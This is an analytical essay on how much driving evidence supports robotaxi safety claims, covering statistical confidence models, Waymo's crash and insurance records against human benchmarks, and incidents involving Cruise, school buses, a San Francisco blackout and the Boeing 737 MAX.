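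Near misses matter because testing fails to reveal many rare events. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who has collected 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from that data. If there are 100 kinds of such events, about 37 will be absent, and together these will occur about once every 2.7 million miles.

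Koopman and Wagner's approach still requires a decision to deploy under uncertainty, and they acknowledge that the true risk could turn out to be unacceptable. They also don't calculate how many vehicles a given amount of evidence would justify. A company could use the safety case to decide whether to start and the confidence horizon to limit the size of each stage.

Bishop and colleagues don't answer Koopman's objection directly, but their assumptions provide part of an answer. They expect developers to have good reasons for confidence before the first vehicle operates. Under their formula, an operator who wants 95% confidence over a future period a hundred times as long as past operation needs almost 95% confidence before starting, so accident-free miles cannot make up for a weak initial safety case.

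In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) accepts Koopman's point that the assumption of unchanging conditions is normally wrong. He still finds calculations that rely on it useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic. This is a good argument for using the formula to check a company's claims, but a much weaker one for letting the company test on the public because the formula permits it. In their slides, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) added strict monitoring during operation and more modest backup claims that an assessor could hold with higher confidence.

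### When the software or the city changes

If an assessor were certain that an update made a car no worse, the old version's miles would count in full as evidence for the new version. Zhao and colleagues model the more usual case, in which the assessor is not certain. Their model also applies to a car that moves to a new city.

As in their model for a fixed car, the assessor is 90% confident that the old version meets the engineering goal ε. Call this confidence a, and let c be the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. After A miles without a death in the old version and B in the new one, the confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers is at least

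G / (G + H + J),

where

- G = (a + c − 1)(1 − ε)^(A+B), for the case in which both versions meet the goal
- H = (1 − a)(1 − θ)^(A+B), for the case in which both are just worse than human drivers
- J = (1 − c)(1 − l)^A (1 − θ)^B, for the case in which the old version was almost perfect and the update made it just worse than human drivers.

As before, θ is the human death rate and l is the lowest rate any real car could achieve. Miles driven by the old version reduce H but hardly affect J, because an almost perfect old version would have caused no deaths anyway. Only miles driven by the updated version can rule out a harmful update.

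The table shows how many miles the new version must drive to reach 95% confidence. Zhao and colleagues give the results for when the old version has driven 69 million miles, which is enough to reach 95% confidence in that version. The last column applies their formula without any miles from the old version.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles after 69 million old ones | New miles with no old ones |
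|---|---|---|
| 100% | none | 69 million |
| 99% | about 19 million | 79 million |
| 80% | about 170 million | 194 million |

The old record reduces the new driving required by three quarters at 99% confidence, but by only about a tenth at 80%. At the rate Waymo's cars drive in California, they would take about seven weeks to cover 19 million miles and 15 months to cover 170 million. A company that updates its software every few months could not finish the longer test before its next update.

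The new version needs 170 million miles, compared with 69 million for the old one, because the assessor had direct grounds for believing that the old version met the goal but knows only how the new one probably compares with it. If the company could justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, it could ignore the old miles and start again with a 69-million-mile test. Zhao and colleagues advise against discarding knowledge but suggest calculating the result both ways.

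More miles driven by the old version can eventually make the claim harder to support. With 99% confidence in the update, the new version would need no miles of its own once the old version had driven about 93 million. Beyond about 14 billion old miles, it would need some again, because a record that long suggests that the old version was almost perfect, which makes it more plausible that the update made things worse. No company is close to 14 billion miles, but with less confidence in the update, the problem starts at far fewer miles.

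*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) combines direct confidence in a system's safety in both the old and new settings with a judgement about which setting is safer. In its example, a car has driven in a city in autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. For each period, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 scenario in 10,000, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the warmer months are no more dangerous, because 9% of scenarios are adverse in those months, compared with 14% in the colder ones.

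With these figures, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, a large reduction for a seemingly mild change, and further winter driving adds less and less. The 90% is also a judgement, which the weather statistics support but don't determine. Summer has less rain but may have more children on bicycles, and a car that handles rain well could still be bad at predicting what children will do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes for later work.

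### How Waymo decides when to expand

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company applies the same review before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, who all work for Waymo, describe the review's twelve criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025).

For one criterion, Waymo predicts its collision rate per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with a human benchmark. The prediction combines real and simulated collisions and near misses from testing and earlier operation. For another, Waymo stages conflicts started by other road users and compares the software's performance with a reference, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver. Other criteria cover pedestrians and cyclists, traffic rules, cars that block the road, cybersecurity and unresolved bugs.

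Favarò and colleagues don't publish the targets. For example, one criterion gives priority to dangerous scenarios above a frequency of "X%", without giving the number. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which metrics to use and then on minimum benchmarks. They also think all the risks can't currently be combined into one figure, so Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results together. A poor result on one measure seldom determines the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments.

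When Waymo's Safety Board approves new software, it sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, divides that mileage among cities and decides how gradually the software will spread. It can also exclude conditions such as dense fog. The mileage limits serve the same purpose as a confidence horizon. But Waymo doesn't publish the targets for its criteria, so outsiders can't check whether the record supports the limits.

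Waymo's recent expansions show the stages in practice. In November 2025, Waymo announced driverless operation in Miami in *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), with Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to follow within weeks. Public rides would begin in 2026. In February 2026, Waymo announced that those four cities were ready for riders, and in April it opened the service to everyone in Miami and Orlando. Delaying public rides protects passengers, but pedestrians share the road with driverless cars from the first stage.

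Waymo was more cautious with a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. In 2026, it began driving these cars with a human specialist on board to validate the system before driving without one (Waymo, 2026). The announcement gives no number of miles or failures that would end this stage.

By September 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million autonomous miles, and Waymo (2026) still referred readers to the 2025 paper for its criteria. Those miles come from many software versions and cities, so even if nobody had died, an assessor using Zhao and colleagues' model could not simply count them all as evidence for the current version's safety.

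Koopman (2025) also questions the standard behind the twelve criteria, the absence of unreasonable risk. In slides from June, he argues that meeting this standard only means a car is not dangerous enough to recall, and that acceptable safety requires more. He compares such a car to food that is merely not poisonous.

None of these Waymo documents contains a numerical gate, meaning a published figure the company must reach before it removes the safety driver or enters a city. Regulators have set some numbers, but these depend little on accumulated evidence. The European cap on registrations and the American cap on Zoox's vehicles don't rise with a clean record. California's proposed minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage is closer to a gate, though Waymo's California fleet drives that far in just over three hours. With the 90% starting confidence from the hospital example, 50,000 miles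 without a failure would support a 97.4% chance of another 50,000 without one.

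## Records and incidents of deployed fleets

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for their crash records to test safety claims that no small trial could settle. Waymo's published record, by far the longest, is strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but it can't yet show the same for deaths. Crash counts also leave out failures that don't cause a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus.

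### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same counties. A crash counts no matter who caused it, and its severity is rated by the worst injury to anyone involved.

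| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Human benchmark for the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
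| Injury to a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63% to 92% |

The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals do not account for uncertainty in the human benchmark.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash reports and official mileage figures. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city. For the "any reported injury" row, it raises the benchmark because it assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police. It does not apply this correction to the rows for serious injuries and airbags.

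In earlier peer-reviewed papers, Waymo's researchers used similar methods on less driving. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. In a second paper, covering 56.7 million miles, they divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Intersections still show the largest reduction, with 15 injury crashes against a benchmark of 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes is much smaller, with 88 against a benchmark of 169, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Among crashes with airbag deployments, the difference is not statistically significant for two types, head-on crashes (9 against 13) and secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision (19 against 30).

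### Injuries and deaths

Three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles give a 95% upper bound of one per 35 million miles, compared with a human benchmark of about one per 4.7 million. For crashes causing any injury, the upper bound is one per 1.3 million miles, compared with one per 265,000 for human drivers. Both upper bounds would remain below the human rates even if the benchmarks contained large errors.

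CleanTechnica (2025) describes the three serious crashes then in Waymo's data, two of which killed someone. In one of the fatal crashes, a speeding driver pushed another car into a stopped Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and a hit-and-run driver then struck the rider. According to the company's filing, in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11713*, the Waymo was slowing to let a pedestrian cross a driveway. Human drivers caused all three crashes, but excluding them from Waymo's record would be fair only if the human benchmark also excluded crashes that its drivers did not cause.

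*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provides a suitable human rate of involvement in fatal crashes. It counts 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. At that rate, 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 95% standard. Waymo also says it has not driven far enough to test its record on deaths.

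Another 14 million miles without a fatal crash, which the fleet would drive in less than a month, would bring the upper bound below this human rate. A third fatal crash would raise the total distance needed to 352 million miles. As in robot trials, checking repeatedly until the test passes would overstate the confidence.

The result depends heavily on the unit. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts people killed, and a fleet with two deaths would need to drive 578 million miles to beat it. But a crash between two human drivers adds two vehicles' mileage to the national total, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver adds only the Waymo's mileage to the company's. In Waymo's example, which covers all police-reported crashes in 2022, the national rate was 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The rate of crashed vehicles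 is the right one to compare with a fleet's.

Later crashes will change the totals. In July 2026, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved and struck a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). In November, a car hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection in Phoenix, and one person suffered life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Counting both crashes as serious would barely affect the comparison of serious injuries, but a death in either could determine whether the difference in fatal crashes is statistically significant.

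### Insurance claims

Insurers' records can include crashes that no one reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make against a car's driver or owner, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property damage claims were 76% less frequent for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, and there were no injury claims.

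The follow-up study covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 9 property claims where human drivers would have had 78, a reduction of 88%, and 2 injury claims where they would have had 26, a reduction of 92%. Because there were only two injury claims, the 95% interval for the injury reduction is wide, from about 72% to 99%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars that have modern driver assistance. Against those cars, the reductions were 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims.

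Claims reflect responsibility more closely than crash counts do, but they also depend on how willing people are to claim. People may be more willing to claim against a large technology company than against a private driver. That bias would make Waymo look worse, so it is unlikely to explain Waymo's favorable result.

### A count by outside researchers

Teoh and colleagues classified crashes themselves instead of using Waymo's classifications. They took the federal reports that companies must file after automated vehicles crash, removed duplicates and unsuitable cases, and read the remaining 736 from 2021 to 2024. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and its well-known brand. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

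Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often.

Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Its rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes. The interval for that estimate, 0.38 to 3.69, is compatible with Waymo being much safer or much more dangerous for cyclists. Waymo's longer record shows that it is safer for them, at least as measured by crashes with injuries.

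### Which human drivers should Waymo beat?

Estimates of the human benchmark differ most for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers had 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.73 in Los Angeles. With Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, these rates become 1.96 and 2.54, almost the same as Waymo's benchmarks of 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco, they found a rate of 1.27, which becomes 1.87 after the correction, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71.

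Part of the difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanised area, including suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the streets its cars use. But a factor of 3.6 is large, and outsiders should want to know how much of it comes from the weighting. If the lower figure were right, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco would still be below the human one, but by 64% instead of 90%.

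Others object to using the average driver as the benchmark. ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* points out that the average includes very old cars without modern safety technology. The insurance study's comparison with newer cars addresses this objection well. A comparison with the careful and competent driver in the UN rules is harder, because nobody records how many miles such people drive. If careful drivers had half the average injury crash rate, Waymo's 82% advantage over the average driver would shrink to 64% over careful drivers.

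Ride-hailing drivers might be a fairer comparison, since they do the same job. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared human Uber drivers in San Francisco with early automated fleets. Automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the Uber drivers, and Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often than Waymo's. At the time, Waymo had reported only about a million driverless miles to the state regulator. Waymo says there are still no public data on ride-hailing drivers that cover a wide range of crash outcomes.

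### Unreported crashes and empty cars

Without the correction for unreported human crashes, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%. The correction is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. The serious-injury result doesn't use this correction, and neither does the study by Teoh and colleagues, which tried to remove crashes that a human driver would not have reported.

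A more serious complication is that 31 of the 64 Waymos in police-reportable crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people were there to get hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 6 of the 31 empty cars were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 occupied ones. If crashes of empty cars had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and Waymo's advantage would have been 66% instead of 75%.

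Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the same effect across all companies. Among crashes above a certain severity, 66% of those with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of those with driverless cars. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. The correction is imperfect because cars with passengers may take different routes at different times from empty ones.

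Waymo replies that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The 82% fall in airbag deployments is good evidence that empty seats explain only part of the benefit. Having no driver who could be hurt is also a real advantage for the public, although extra traffic from empty cars could cancel it.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained in a letter to the US Senate that about 80% of Waymo's crashes are rear-end impacts, compared with about 30% for human drivers (Hawkins, *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*). The high share could mean that the cars brake in ways people don't expect, or that other types of crash have become rare. Teoh and colleagues estimated that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval, from 65% less to 3% more,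 just includes no difference.

### Roads, weather and software versions

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and none of its five cities gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo can also suspend service in bad conditions, and Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that it did so in Atlanta because of floods. The human benchmark includes crashes by people who keep driving through floods.

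Some differences between Waymo's driving and human driving make the comparison less favorable to Waymo. In the study by Teoh and colleagues, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo does more of its driving at night, when crash rates are higher, a benchmark that ignores the time of day understates its advantage. Waymo says it can't adjust for this with the official mileage figures.

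The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. Pooling is reasonable for measuring a technology's average effect, but that average may differ from the risk of the one version a passenger rides in.

Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles and 94% fewer at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). The figure is now 95%. These percentages are consistent with a count of three serious crashes throughout. If so, the cars drove the latest 100 million miles without a serious crash, and those miles alone give an upper bound of one serious crash per 34 million miles. The count could still rise because Waymo classifies a crash as "unknown" until it has the police report.

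A single version would have to drive 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it was better than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drives that far in about three and a half weeks, so the company could check each major release for serious injuries soon after deployment, but not before.

### How independent is the evidence?

Waymo employees wrote most of the peer-reviewed papers, and Swiss Re did its studies with the company. Waymo says it publishes the data so that anyone can repeat the calculations. Teoh and colleagues did similar calculations and also found a large reduction, which is the strongest reason to believe the company's result.

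Their study still depends on Waymo for the mileage and on operators for the descriptions of crashes. These descriptions can affect how a crash is assessed, as Jang found by using a language model to identify the striking vehicle from them. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other, but the model identified only 7 of these. Jang thinks the operators' wording influenced the model. Among 512 crashes in which a separate field named a police agency, the model rated 240 as not worth reporting, almost always because the description did not mention the police.

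Teoh and colleagues propose a single record for each crash, standard codes for damage and injuries, and compulsory monthly mileage reports. They think reading every crash description is impractical as fleets grow.

### Other robotaxi companies

No comparable rate exists for Waymo's competitors, because they publish little or no mileage data. The table shows crash counts from Teoh and colleagues for 2021 to 2024, including crashes with a safety driver on board.

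| Company | Crashes studied | Possibly police-reportable | Mileage suitable for a crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 488 | 89 | yes, for driverless operation |
| Cruise | 141 | 50 | no |
| Zoox | 53 | 10 | no |
| Others | 54 | 10 | no |

A company can have a high share of serious crashes because it has very few minor ones, so the larger share of police-reportable crashes at Cruise doesn't show that its cars were more dangerous per mile.

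It is hard to judge a fleet's safety from incident counts alone. When Audacy compared Tesla's service in Austin with Waymo, Tesla had reported 15 incidents since its launch in June 2025, with fewer than 40 cars, and Waymo had reported 60 over the same period, with 200 cars. That is roughly 0.4 incidents per car for Tesla and 0.3 for Waymo. But most of the Teslas carried a human safety monitor, the cars may have driven very different distances, and Tesla had removed the descriptions of its crashes from the public files. Baidu announces ride totals for Apollo Go, its robotaxi service in China, but there is no public file of crashes to compare them with.

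Dividing incident counts by mileage from a mismatched source does not give a reliable rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. It cautions against comparing this rate with human crash rates, partly because the incidents include near misses and software anomalies.

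### Drones, factory robots and surgical robots

Zipline, a drone delivery company, says its aircraft have flown more than 100 million miles. At an assumed 60 miles an hour, that is about 1.7 million flight hours. If none of those flights killed anyone on the ground, the 95% upper bound would be 1.8 deaths per million hours, nearly twice SORA's target. Many of the flights were over rural Africa, so they provide only weak evidence about crashes in an American suburb. Most other operators publish at most their number of deliveries, which can't be converted into a rate per hour without the flight times.

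Deaths involving factory robots are better documented than workers' exposure to the robots. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017. In most of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. If an average of 150,000 robots were in use during that period, the rate was about one death per 95,000 robot-years. This rate is a poor guide to the risk from a robot that works beside people, because most factory robots operate behind fences. A useful rate would require the number of hours that workers spend within a robot's reach, which national statistics do not record.

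For surgical robots, the number of operations is fairly well known, but the number of deaths and injuries the robots caused is not. Researchers searched the FDA's database of device reports for 2000 to 2013 and found 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period, or about 12,000 for each reported death. Hospitals and manufacturers don't report every event, however, and a report doesn't establish that the robot caused the harm. Surgeons also controlled these machines, so the figure is not a failure rate for a learned model.

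### Cruise, October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

Engineers whom Cruise commissioned to investigate found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had not recognised that the pedestrian was under the car. Cruise's cars moved out of traffic after a side impact, which is often sensible. The technical fault was assuming that the car would correctly identify what it had hit before it moved again. A simulation that ended each scenario at the first collision would never have tested this assumption. The dragging also doesn't add to a crash count, because the robotaxi had already hit her.

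The other fault was organisational. Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and tried to play the video, but internet problems disrupted some of the showings and the staff did not mention the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first federal crash report. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA and admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. Anyone calculating a failure rate from such reports has to trust that the company describes its failures honestly, because the confidence level doesn't account for dishonest reporting.

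### Waymo and school buses

In late 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to make the legally required stop for school buses that were letting children on or off. Austin's school district had counted 19 cases by early December, some after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. That month, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars through a software update. Hawkins reports that more cases followed the recall, and CBS News reports that the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation.

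The definition of failure was part of the problem. None of the 19 cars hit a child, so they added nothing to the injury figures, but 19 injury-free passes rule out only an injury risk above about 15% per pass. Counting illegal passes as failures would have exposed the fault without anyone being hurt. Waymo's release criteria do cover traffic rules, but the company has not published its targets for them.

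The fault was also correlated between machines, because every car that met a school bus ran software with the same mistake. Shared software also makes correction faster, but the later cases show that the first attempts did not fully work.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars stopped at intersections around the city. The company said its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that some cars had to wait for a reply and blocked traffic.

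The delay occurred because the machines' requests for help were correlated. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help a day. One remote worker can handle the requests if they are spread evenly over the day, but it takes 100 workers if they all arrive within the same ten minutes. The average daily rate is the same in both cases, so even an accurate measurement of it on ordinary days would not show how many workers are needed when requests coincide.

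The definition of failure also matters, because a stationary car normally counts as safe. Cars usually stop when their software is uncertain, which is reasonable for a single car on a quiet street but less so when dozens of cars block the routes that fire engines need. In March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Hawkins notes that such incidents rarely appear in federal crash data. To limit them, a city would need a separate bound on blocked emergency vehicles, including how many cars may stop at once.

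### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX crashes show how an assumption about people can invalidate a safety analysis, although the aircraft had no learned model. Boeing had added software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Faulty readings triggered the software repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

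Boeing's engineers assumed that if the software activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within a few seconds. They therefore classified the failure in normal flight as "major" instead of catastrophic. The FAA's guidance allows major failures about 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. The classification also meant that the ban on single failures causing a catastrophe did not apply, so the software could rely on one sensor at a time.

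The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses without simulating the sensor fault. On the accident flights, the fault also set off several warnings, which made it harder for the crews to work out what was wrong. The original error was therefore an assumption about how pilots would respond, and it affected every aircraft with the same software.

Boeing then failed to correct the error. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline crews needed.

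After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It allowed the aircraft to keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The thousands of safe flights in between provided little evidence that the instructions would work, because crews needed them only when the sensor failed.
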